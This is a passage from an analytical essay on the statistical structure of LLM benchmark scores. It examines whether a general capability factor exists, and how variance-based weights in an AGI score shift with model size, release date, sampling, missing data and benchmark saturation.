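Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.5K₂) / 0.75, and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ swapped. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally among people, x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.8, again without a common cause.

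*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Thomson's theory and mutualism are compatible with a form of psychometric *g* but not with psychological *g*. For language models, the paper suggests, a shared mechanism such as the network architecture would be closer to psychological *g*, while shared training text or a general improvement over time would be closer to psychometric *g*. It also notes that developers optimise models for known benchmarks, which has no counterpart in research on human intelligence.

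The paper looks for separate abilities underneath the general factor by subtracting the first principal component from the results of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. The paper interprets this as specialisation that the general factor hides, but the subtraction itself would produce an average of about −0.25, whatever abilities the models have. This is because the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero.

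### Model size

A model's parameter count is the number of adjustable values it contains, and people have no equivalent. Developers choose this number and, for open models, publish it, so researchers can measure its effect. Kearns suspected that the general factors in earlier studies largely reflected model size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, for example, size accounted for a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

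To test this, Kearns used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which early language models did worse than the average person. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, identifying a shape from the code that draws it, and keeping track of objects that people swap.

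The subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each subtask's scores from the logarithm of model size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. When Kearns correlated the parts of the scores that size did not explain, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

A fall of about this size is what one would expect from the standard formula for controlling for a third variable. If size explains 30% of the variance in each of two subtasks that correlate at 0.64, the correlation after controlling for size is

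(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.49

Size would have to explain 64% of the variance in both sets of scores to account for the whole correlation. It partly explains why scores rise together, but most of the correlation remains after controlling for size.

Kearns's main experiment makes a stronger claim. It compares four factor models, each with five factors. Two use raw scores, and two use the logistic transformation described earlier, which stretches out both ends of the scale. One model in each pair also includes size as a variable that influences the factors. The percentages here are shares of the variance that the factors explain:

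| Scores | Size included | Largest factors | Root mean square error of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw** | no | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| **Raw** | yes | not reported | 0.089 |
| **Transformed** | no | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| **Transformed** | yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns compares the first row with the last and concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is illusory. But the third row includes no information about size and has almost the same factors as the last. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size changed very little. *One Capability or Many?* originally set one of its thresholds on the understanding that correcting for size had reduced the share from 72% to 41%. Its final version says this reading was mistaken.

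The transformation doesn't always have this effect. In the newer data that *One Capability or Many?* analyses, a similar transformation raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Kearns's, because the paper calculates shares before rotation, when a general factor is at its largest, while Kearns's factors can correlate with each other.

The 41% and 37% factors probably correlate. Size explains 53% of the variance in one factor and 37% in another, so their correlations with size are about 0.73 and 0.61. Even if size were the only link between these two factors, they would correlate at about 0.73 × 0.61 = 0.45. An analyst could therefore still place a general factor above them.

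The new factors may also partly sort tasks by difficulty. In the factor model with both changes, the first factor covers simple tasks such as counting objects, and scores on it rise at the smallest language model sizes. The second covers sarcasm and some logical reasoning, and scores on it rise at larger sizes. The third covers tasks with several steps, such as tracking swapped objects, and scores on it are high mainly in the largest language models.

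Including size also improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure how well a statistical model fits, with a penalty for complexity. This shows that a language model's size helps to predict its scores, but that would also be true if size worked by raising general ability, so neither result is strong evidence that the general factor is illusory. The measures of absolute fit, including the one in the table, got slightly worse.

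The other result comes from a test comparing the new model's predictions with those of a PCA-based method. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how those capabilities related to it, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for size alone. The new model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in average error came from a single subtask, working out when someone was free during the day. Kearns's significance test treats the two lists of errors as unrelated. Pairing them by subtask is more sensitive and gives a p-value of about 0.18, still not significant. The PCA method also used raw scores, so even a clear win would not have shown that including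 size was the reason.

Model size and ability may also be compatible explanations of the general factor. Older children do better than younger ones on almost every mental test, so a sample of mixed ages has a strong general factor. Psychologists adjust for age when they want to know whether a child is advanced or behind, but the unadjusted score is the right measure of what a child can do, since older children can do more. An AGI score is likewise meant to measure what a system can do. If a larger network makes a model better at reasoning, adjusting for size removes some of that ability from the score.

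According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, earlier work found that the main components of benchmark scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute within certain model families. Models in a family usually share a design and much of their training data, so the trend is good evidence that scale itself improves many abilities together. It doesn't show whether scale does this by improving one underlying ability or many separate ones.

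### Release date

Developers of the strongest models mostly don't disclose the models' sizes, so recent studies use release dates instead. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and an overall capability score across 757 models. It does not determine whether capability has one dimension or several.

A shared trend can make unrelated abilities look closely connected. Suppose coding and translation scores each improve by 20 points a year for separate reasons. Among models released at the same time, the scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. In a sample spread evenly over three years, the trend contributes a variance of 60² / 12 = 300 to each ability, and the differences between models of the same date contribute 100. Across the whole sample, the two abilities correlate at 300 / 400 = 0.75.

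*One Capability or Many?* tested how much of the general factor such a trend could explain. It used 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. After the paper removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the explained variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, as the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

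For the 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for compute as well did not reduce the share further. Newer models tend to use more compute, so the two measures largely overlap. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* likewise found that a strong first component remained after it removed the time trend from a smaller sample.

Release date is a proxy for better data, better training methods, larger budgets and everything else that changes over time, and much of this change is real progress. Adjusting for it does show that scores don't correlate only because newer models are better, since models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on others too.

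### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines whether scores rise together because abilities are connected or because developers work on all of them. It applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimates each missing score from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the strongest pattern in the data.

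The first component accounts for about half of the variance. The article lists the component's 12 largest weights, which are all positive and range from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI interprets the component as a general capability dimension with fairly even weights.

The weights are less even across the whole battery. The squares of all the weights add up to 1, and these 12 account for 0.80 of that, leaving 0.20 for the other benchmarks. Those include OSWorld, which tests computer use, and VideoMME, which tests video understanding. An AGI score that used this component would give computer use and video less weight than graduate-level science.

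The second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce. It has positive weights on tasks that involve office work or operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and difficult mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that score highest on the component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component's signs are arbitrary, so it could equally have been named after OpenAI.

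*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) similarly finds that two dimensions approximate a different public score matrix well. It predicted the other scores of 27 new models with a median error of 4.83 points, using only five scores from each new model and data from models released earlier.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce data like this:

- In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. A developer who improves it improves everything.
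- In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work.

AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, a program that became better than any human at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

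Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that act independently, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also notes that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one area carried over to the others. Accurate predictions from a few scores don't help decide between the two worlds, because they would also be possible in the contingent world as long as developers kept roughly the same priorities.

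The article proposes testing whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that no model has trained on, correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Another difficulty is that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make general capability look less general than it is.

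The image version of Raven's matrices comes close to such a test, and its near-zero correlation with standard benchmarks fits the contingent world better. But that result came from only ten models and could reflect weak vision rather than weak reasoning.

### What happens when developers train one ability

A more direct way to distinguish the two worlds is to train a model in one area and test it in others. Several experiments in 2026 did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Training on any one subject should improve the others in the deep world, but should improve only that subject in the contingent world.

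Mathematics scores improve after almost any training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on data from one of four areas at a time. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 20 percentage points in every case. Training on mathematics helped most and training on puzzles least. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

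Other abilities benefit much less. In *When Domains Interact*, logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training on logic and puzzles, and science was in between. *Where and What to Reward?* found that progress on open-ended tasks required a model to score the answers, and that gains were larger when the training prompts were more open-ended. Automatically checking whether answers were right or wrong brought only limited gains on these tasks.

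Improvement can also carry over mainly in one direction. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several proposed solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing computer programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. This may be partly because automatic tests of programs are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, which makes the training signal noisier. *ROSS* (2026), which retrains a model on selected parts of its own answers, found a similar difference. The version trained on mathematics improved on every coding and instruction-following benchmark in the comparison, while the version trained on code performed about the same overall on benchmarks outside coding.

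The same training can have opposite effects on different models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not everything else.

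Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles Thomson's. A model has a stock of problem-solving strategies, and training makes it use the successful ones more often. Its performance on another task improves if the same strategies work there, and declines if the task requires strategies that the model now uses less. In their sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, so training did more than reinforce the original model's most common strategies.

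In these results, abilities do help one another, but unevenly, and some hardly benefit from the rest, so neither world fits exactly. The experiments cover only relatively small open models, late in their training. Mathematics may improve so easily because the models had already learned a lot of it from their original training text, and any reinforcement learning taught them to use it. The experiments don't show whether abilities develop together during that original training, which is much longer.

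Uneven transfer can distort weights. Suppose that three skills are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that a model's mathematics score is their sum. Mathematics then correlates at 0.58 with each skill. Because mathematics gains from all three skills, PCA gives it 37% of the weight and each skill 21%, even though improving mathematics directly would help none of them.

### What each cause would mean for a definition of AGI

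A high weight has a different meaning under each explanation:

| Why scores rise together | What a high weight would indicate |
|---|---|
| **One underlying ability** | the benchmark measures that ability accurately |
| **Size and computing power** | scores improve reliably as models get larger |
| **Release date** | scores have improved steadily over the period sampled |
| **Shared training data** | the benchmark draws on much of what models learn from common text |
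| **Broad investment** | the benchmark tests what the best-resourced developers work on |
| **Abilities that help each other** | the ability gains from many others, or contributes to them |

The first explanation best justifies using the weights, because the total would then estimate a real ability that applies to every task. But the choice of weights would also matter least in that case. If one ability accounted for nearly all the differences between models, almost any set of positive weights would rank them in nearly the same order, and a few accurate benchmarks could replace the full set.

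If investment is the main cause, the choice of weights matters much more, and the general factor is a poor guide for choosing them. Long-term memory would get little weight while developers neglected it, and more once the leading companies worked on it and pulled ahead of the rest. The definition of AGI would therefore change even though the abilities of a well-educated adult had not. Developers who targeted the resulting score would also have a reason to keep investing in the abilities that already had high weights.

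Size and release date fall between these cases. Larger and newer models may really be better at many things, so a score that rises with size and release date isn't necessarily wrong. But weights based on them favour the abilities that have improved most predictably with the methods of the time, so an ability that needs a new method could have a low weight for years.

Thomson's explanation better supports using the factor to define generality. If benchmarks correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills, the ones that draw on the most skills get the most weight, which is reasonable for a measure of breadth. However, the factor would reflect only skills that the battery happens to cover, and a skill that appears in only one benchmark would not count.

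## How the weights change with the models and benchmarks sampled

Variance-based weights depend on the models and benchmarks sampled. Adding a few benchmarks or replacing older models with newer ones changes the weights, even if no model's abilities have changed.

### Adding benchmarks of the same kind

If a battery has one test of ability X and one of ability Y, and the two correlate positively, PCA gives each 50% of the weight. If the battery then gains two more tests of X, and the three X tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.3 with the Y test, repeated multiplication by the correlation matrix, as in the earlier example, gives weights in the proportions 1 : 1 : 1 : 0.51. Y's share is now 0.51 / 3.51 = 15%, and X has the other 85%.

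The weight of the single Y test keeps falling as the number of X tests grows:

| Number of X tests | Plain average | PCA | One-factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 50% | cannot be determined |
| **2** | 33% | 23% | 4% |
| **3** | 25% | 15% | 3% |
| **5** | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| **10** | 9% | 4% | 1% |

Adding X tests also reduces Y's weight in a plain average, but PCA reduces it faster because each new X test makes the first component more like X. In one-factor analysis, the factor is nearly identical to X once there are two X tests. Under PCA, two more tests of Y would bring each ability's weight back to 50%. The scores don't indicate how many tests of each ability a battery should have.

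In real batteries, the number of benchmarks of each kind can affect the weights more than any other property of the benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, by Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first component, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097, where equal weights would be 0.087. An ability's total weight therefore depends mostly on how many benchmarks test it, and most of the scores in this collection come from mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge. The weights may look more equal than they should, though, because 77% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score and the researchers filled them in with predictions from a two-factor model.

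A different kind of test battery can also make the first component much smaller. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological experiments, such as repeating digits backwards and naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The first component explained 39% of the variance, compared with at least 77% in the study of 156 models by Haznitrama and colleagues. The choice of tests may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different models and some of the experiments worked poorly on language models. In one experiment, which involved betting on answers, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Still, a researcher who took weights from these 13 tests would have much less reason to treat models as differing along a single dimension.

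### Which models are in the sample

A wider range of models raises the correlations between benchmarks, which can also change the weights. Suppose the battery with three X tests and one Y test describes models of similar overall strength. If much weaker and much stronger models are added, so that overall strength contributes equally to every test and has twice the standard deviation of the original scores, the correlations among the X tests rise from 0.80 to 0.96, and their correlations with Y rise from 0.30 to 0.86. PCA then gives Y 24% of the weight instead of 15%. Narrowing the sample again would reverse the change, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

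Epoch AI describes one benchmark in its data that covers a wide range of models and one that covers a narrow range. The time-horizon tests of METR, an evaluation group, have results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so it may rank some models differently than other benchmarks do.

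Copies of a model also distort correlations. For example, suppose a sample has three unrelated benchmarks and eight models, one for every combination of above and below average, so all the correlations are zero. Nine developers then each release a lightly modified copy of the model that is good at the first two benchmarks and bad at the third. If the copies score the same as the original, the first two benchmarks correlate at 0.35 with each other and at −0.35 with the third. An analyst might conclude that the first two share an ability, even though they correlate only because developers copied one popular model.

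Studies differ in whether they include the same model at more than one setting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model, so that near-identical rows would not make the table look simpler than it was. Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* analyses 96 configurations, but some differ only in their reasoning setting, so they represent fewer than 96 models.

Removing exact copies still leaves families of related models. The 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested belong to 23 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. If models within a family were identical and the families were of equal size, the sample would contain only 23 independent cases, and its margins of error would be about 1.5 times as wide as with 54 independent models. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly drew whole families at random and refitted the factors. They compared each new set of loadings with the original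 using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional. For the second factor, the median was 0.94, but the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to nearly 1. In some samples, the second factor was therefore largely different, and weights based on it would have changed too.

### Missing scores and mastered benchmarks

Developers report results on the benchmarks they choose, so most score matrices have large gaps. Before filtering, the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells contained a score. After merging near-duplicates, they required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Requiring 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark would have left 41 models and 69 benchmarks, and they consider other thresholds equally reasonable. Any benchmark with too few scores gets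 a weight of zero, whatever it measures.

Zhu left MMMU-Pro, the leaderboard's only test of image understanding, out of the main analysis because requiring a score on it would have cut the number of models with complete scores from 96 to at most 66. That was sensible for a study of work-related benchmarks, but weights derived from the remaining 12 benchmarks would assign nothing to vision because too few models had taken MMMU-Pro.

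Missing scores also affect which models remain. Of the 421 configurations that met Zhu's minimum, the 96 with complete scores were those that had been tested on three less common work-related benchmarks. Zhu describes these 96 as frontier configurations and limits the conclusions to them.

A benchmark's weight can also fall as models improve and their scores approach the maximum. Suppose that three benchmarks all correlate at 0.8, so PCA gives each a third of the weight. On one of them, the standard deviation is 10 points for real differences between models and 3 points for random error. Later models nearly all score close to the maximum, which reduces the standard deviation of the real differences to 1 point while the error stays at 3. The benchmark's correlation with the other two drops to 0.26, and its weight falls to 22% under PCA and about 3% under one-factor analysis.

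With the PCA weights, each raw percentage point on this benchmark counts about twice as much as before, because the weights apply to standardised scores and the scores are now much closer together. Most of the remaining variation, however, is noise. Such cases are common. A survey that Zhu cites classed nearly half of 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well. Older benchmarks were more often saturated.

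### Does the general factor rise and fall?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, directly examines changes over time. It covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to systems released in late 2025. Krakauer reports that 42% of the cells in the model-by-benchmark table are filled, although its 246 scores would fill 45% of the 546 cells.

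Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond), and the first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, that share fell to 77%. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models had complete scores, and removing the trends reduced the share from 93% to 81%.

The "rise and fall" comes from splitting the 22 models into four periods. The last column here corrects an error in the published second eigenvalues:

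| Period | Models | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2019 to February 2023** | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| **March 2023 to March 2024** | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| **April to September 2024** | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| **September 2024 to 2025** | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, which improved every ability together. They then began to specialise, and the share fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

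However, the 64% figure comes from four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average, because four points can differ along at most three dimensions. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a recommendation by Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when estimating how well benchmarks agree, since results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. None of the four periods has that many. Krakauer accepts that four models cannot confirm a second factor and calls the evidence suggestive.

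A scaling error inflated the second eigenvalues. The software standardised the scores using a standard deviation that divides by the number of models, n, but the formula for the correlation matrix divided by n − 1. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n / (n − 1), which makes little difference with 100 models but inflates the values by a third with four models and by half with three. The paper's appendix has the correct values for the two middle periods. After correction, the second eigenvalue for the first period no longer passes the Kaiser rule, which requires a value above 1. The one for the last period still does, but with four models, random numbers would usually produce a second eigenvalue above 1 too. The percentages in the table are unaffected, because the error cancels out when each eigenvalue is divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

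A comparison on the five-benchmark battery is somewhat better supported. The first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in how developers build models, since models released within a few months of each other hardly reflect a time trend. Range restriction could also explain it. The two shares imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. Roughly halving the spread in overall strength would lower the correlations by this much if the part of each score specific to one benchmark stayed the same. That is plausible, because average scores rose from 59% to 80%, which left the models less room to differ. The estimates are also imprecise, since with only seven models a single correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95.

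When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, without dropping the older ones, the first component's share on four benchmarks stayed above 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A test for a change in the sequence gave a p-value of 0.004, but as Krakauer also warns, this means little because each share comes from nearly the same models as the one before.

### Specialisation and rotation

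Krakauer also infers that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, but the average leftover correlation of −0.24 is no evidence of this, since subtracting the first component produces about −0.25 by itself. With n benchmarks of equal weight and similar leftover variance, the average is always close to

−1 / (n − 1)

For four benchmarks it is −0.33. This also weakens a check on whether the trade-offs persist. Four of the six pairs in the smaller battery had the same sign in the second and third periods, but all four were negative, and most pairs would be negative whether or not the trade-offs persisted.

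The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs remain positive. The leftover correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as carrying out procedures. But the first pair is also harder, so the grouping may partly reflect difficulty.

If the weights are meant to define general intelligence, the direction of the principal component matters more than its size. Krakauer measured how much each added model changed this direction, using the angle between the lists of PCA weights before and after. No model changed it by more than 0.57 degrees on four benchmarks, but adding DeepSeek V3 changed it by 6.4 degrees on five. Krakauer calls this "the Great Rotation" and treats it as a change in what it means to be generally intelligent.

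The weights change modestly. With five roughly equal weights, a rotation of 6.4 degrees can raise one benchmark's share of the total from 20% to at most about 24.5%. With four, a rotation of 0.57 degrees can raise it from 25% to 25.4%. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample rotates the component by a similar amount, 5.6 degrees, so the result reflects the influence of one unusual model. DeepSeek V3 is not a reasoning model, and leaving out DeepSeek R1, which is one, rotates the component by only 3.2 degrees.

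A sixth benchmark had a much larger effect. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the PCA coefficient of the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 0.45 to 0.20, while those of MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro were between 0.44 and 0.47. The squares of the six coefficients must add up to 1, so HumanEval's share of the total weight would fall from 20% to about 8%. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to rely on tools such as code interpreters for procedural work. But only nine of the 19 models had scores on all six benchmarks, so adding MMLU-Pro also removed the other ten. The remaining nine may have had HumanEval scores too similar to correlate strongly with the other benchmarks.

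### Samples that include models from 2026

Two analyses with newer models found no further decline in the general factor. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026 and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu's benchmarks have little in common with Krakauer's, so the figures don't form a trend, but they make it hard to argue that the general factor disappeared once reasoning models arrived.

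Zeng and Papailiopoulos used data from May 2026 that include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Few of their models had scores on the same benchmarks, so they separately analysed several subsets with no missing scores. The first component explained 90% of the variance for 42 models on four benchmarks, 78% for 11 models on seven, 87% for seven models on ten, and 90% for six models on 13. The share therefore varies by up to 12 points with the subset analysed, nearly as much as the fall from 92% to 77% that Krakauer attributes to specialisation. Small samples also tend to produce higher shares. Six models can differ along at most five dimensions, so the first component would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were random.

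### Stability within a sample and across generations

The best evidence that factors can be stable comes from Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They removed a random 30% of the models, fitted the factors again and measured the angle between the old and new solutions. The angle stayed below 14 degrees over five runs. When they removed one task at a time, it was at most 2.4 degrees. They treat angles up to 25 degrees as strong similarity.

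These results show that the eight factors don't depend on a handful of models or on any single task. But before each comparison, the researchers rotated the new solution to match the original as closely as possible. The test therefore shows that the eight factors together capture much the same variation in scores each time, but it is weaker evidence that a fresh analysis would divide that variation into the same eight skills. Weights based on each factor's share of the variance depend on that division.

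The tests also keep the make-up of the sample nearly the same. The 42 models left after a random cut come from the same years and developers as the 18 removed, and removing one task of 44 hardly changes the balance between kinds of task. In the example with X and Y, removing one X test from a battery of ten X tests and one Y test would leave Y's weight at about 4%, and the battery would pass almost any test of this sort. The weights would be stable but would still reflect an unbalanced choice of tests.

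New generations of models differ systematically from older ones. They are stronger, so older benchmarks separate them less well, and developers may have trained them for abilities that earlier models barely had. Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The average squared error was between 0.32 and 0.42, depending on how many newer models they included, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models.

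Some increase is to be expected because the factors were fitted to the earlier models' scores, but most of it seems to come from the models being newer. In a separate test, the researchers left out 20 models one at a time and reconstructed each one's scores from only 12 tasks, and the error was still just 0.095.

Maimon and colleagues interpret the result as movement within the existing skills rather than new ones. That doesn't fit the measure well, since a model that had only moved along the eight factors would be easy to reconstruct from them, however far it moved. A large reconstruction error means the model's scores differ in ways the factors don't capture. The largest errors came from related models such as Command A and Command R, so the change may be confined to a few families. The researchers recommend re-estimating the factors when these errors grow.

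Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third from three known scores per model. The predictions were better when the method was trained on the middle third than on the oldest third. Two dimensions still worked best for predicting newer models from older ones, so the number of dimensions can stay the same while the relationships between benchmarks change. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the two-dimensional structure as a property of the current data rather than a guarantee about future models, and they advise anyone with a different table of scores to select the most informative benchmarks again.

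## How variance-based weights change an AGI score

People use an AGI score to compare systems and to see how far a system is from 100%. The choice of weights often has little effect on the comparison, but it can have a large effect on the distance from 100%, because variance-based weighting gives no weight to an ability on which all models score alike.

### Why rankings change little

When benchmarks correlate strongly, a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest, so it ends up near the top whichever benchmarks count most. If w and v are two sets of weights for standardised benchmarks with correlation matrix R, the two totals correlate at

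wᵀRv / √(wᵀRw × vᵀRv)

In the earlier example with two mathematics tests and a memory test, one-factor analysis gave weights of 44%, 44% and 12%. The resulting total correlates with an equally weighted total at 0.792 / √(0.838 × 0.778) = 0.98. The model with a mathematics factor gave very different weights of 29%, 29% and 43%, but its total still correlates with the one-factor total at 0.96.

The same happens with weights from real benchmark results. The loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' study of 156 models gave GPQA Diamond a weight of 21% and Humanity's Last Exam a weight of 5%. If a single factor explains the correlations between benchmarks, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.997 with a plain average of the ten standardised benchmarks.

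Wilks (1938) proved a general version of this result in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. As Wainer (1976) summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, almost any weighted sum gives the same prediction if there are enough variables, they correlate positively, and each is scored in the right direction. Wainer adds that equal weights often do better than estimated ones on new data, because they aren't fitted to the quirks and outliers of the old data. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, also finds equal weights robust for prediction, and discusses using them to choose bullets for the Denver police.

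A simple case shows how much depends on the correlations. Suppose that n benchmarks all correlate at r, and that c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. The weighted total then correlates with a plain average at

√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / (1 + (n − 1)r + (1 − r)c²)]

Giving half of the benchmarks no weight and doubling the weight of the others makes c equal to 1. With 12 benchmarks and normally distributed scores, this has the following effect:

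| Correlation between benchmarks | Correlation between totals | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|
| **0.79** | 0.99 | 5% |
| **0.50** | 0.96 | 9% |
| **0.20** | 0.89 | 15% |
| **0** | 0.71 | 25% |

The first row uses the average correlation in *One Capability or Many?*, which also analysed 12 benchmarks. An analyst could ignore six of those benchmarks and still put 95% of pairs in the same order.

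*StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a store, usually weights business results at 70%, reliability at 20% and continuity at 10%. It also ranks models with reliability at 40%, and by business results alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places under all three weightings. GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted for 40%, but their scores under the usual weights were close, at 0.538 and 0.552.

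### When rankings do change

Changing the weights mostly reorders models with similar scores, and those are often the models people want to compare. It helps a buyer choosing between the three best models little to know that all three beat a model from 2023 under any weights. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index that ranks 4,559 languages by their resources, shows a similar pattern. Switching to equal weights gives a ranking that correlates with the original at 0.96 overall, but at only 0.22 within one narrow band of scores.

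Wilks's result also doesn't cover negative weights, which is one reason why PCA and a plain average could rank models so differently in the Chatbot Arena comparison by Maimon and colleagues, where the PCA total averaged several components. *One Capability or Many?* found a similar gap when it predicted scores on work-related benchmarks from scores on the other benchmarks. A plain average explained 77% of the variance, while the first of three rotated factors explained 11%. Rotated factors can give some benchmarks negative weights, which may explain the gap. But the paper also re-estimated the factors for each prediction, so the "first" factor may not have been the same one every time.

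The choice of data can influence an index more than the weighting method does. Howe, Hargreaves and Huttly (2008) reached this conclusion in *Issues in the construction of wealth indices*, which compared five ways of weighting the possessions and housing of 11,280 households in Malawi. Indices built from yes-or-no versions of the data agreed closely with each other, and so did those built from more detailed categories, but agreement between the two groups was lower.

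### Abilities that get no weight

Wealth indices are a useful comparison because their makers often use PCA and have met the zero-variance problem. Vyas and Kumaranayake (2006), in *Constructing socio-economic status indices*, explain that an item owned by every household, or by none, gets a weight of zero. Their results for Brazil and Ethiopia show what happens close to those extremes:

| Item and place | Households that have it | PCA coefficient |
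|---|---|---|
| **Television, urban Ethiopia** | 21.5% | 0.327 |
| **Television, rural Ethiopia** | almost none | 0.024 |
| **Electricity, rural Brazil** | 69.4% | 0.347 |
| **Electricity, urban Brazil** | 98.7% | 0.158 |

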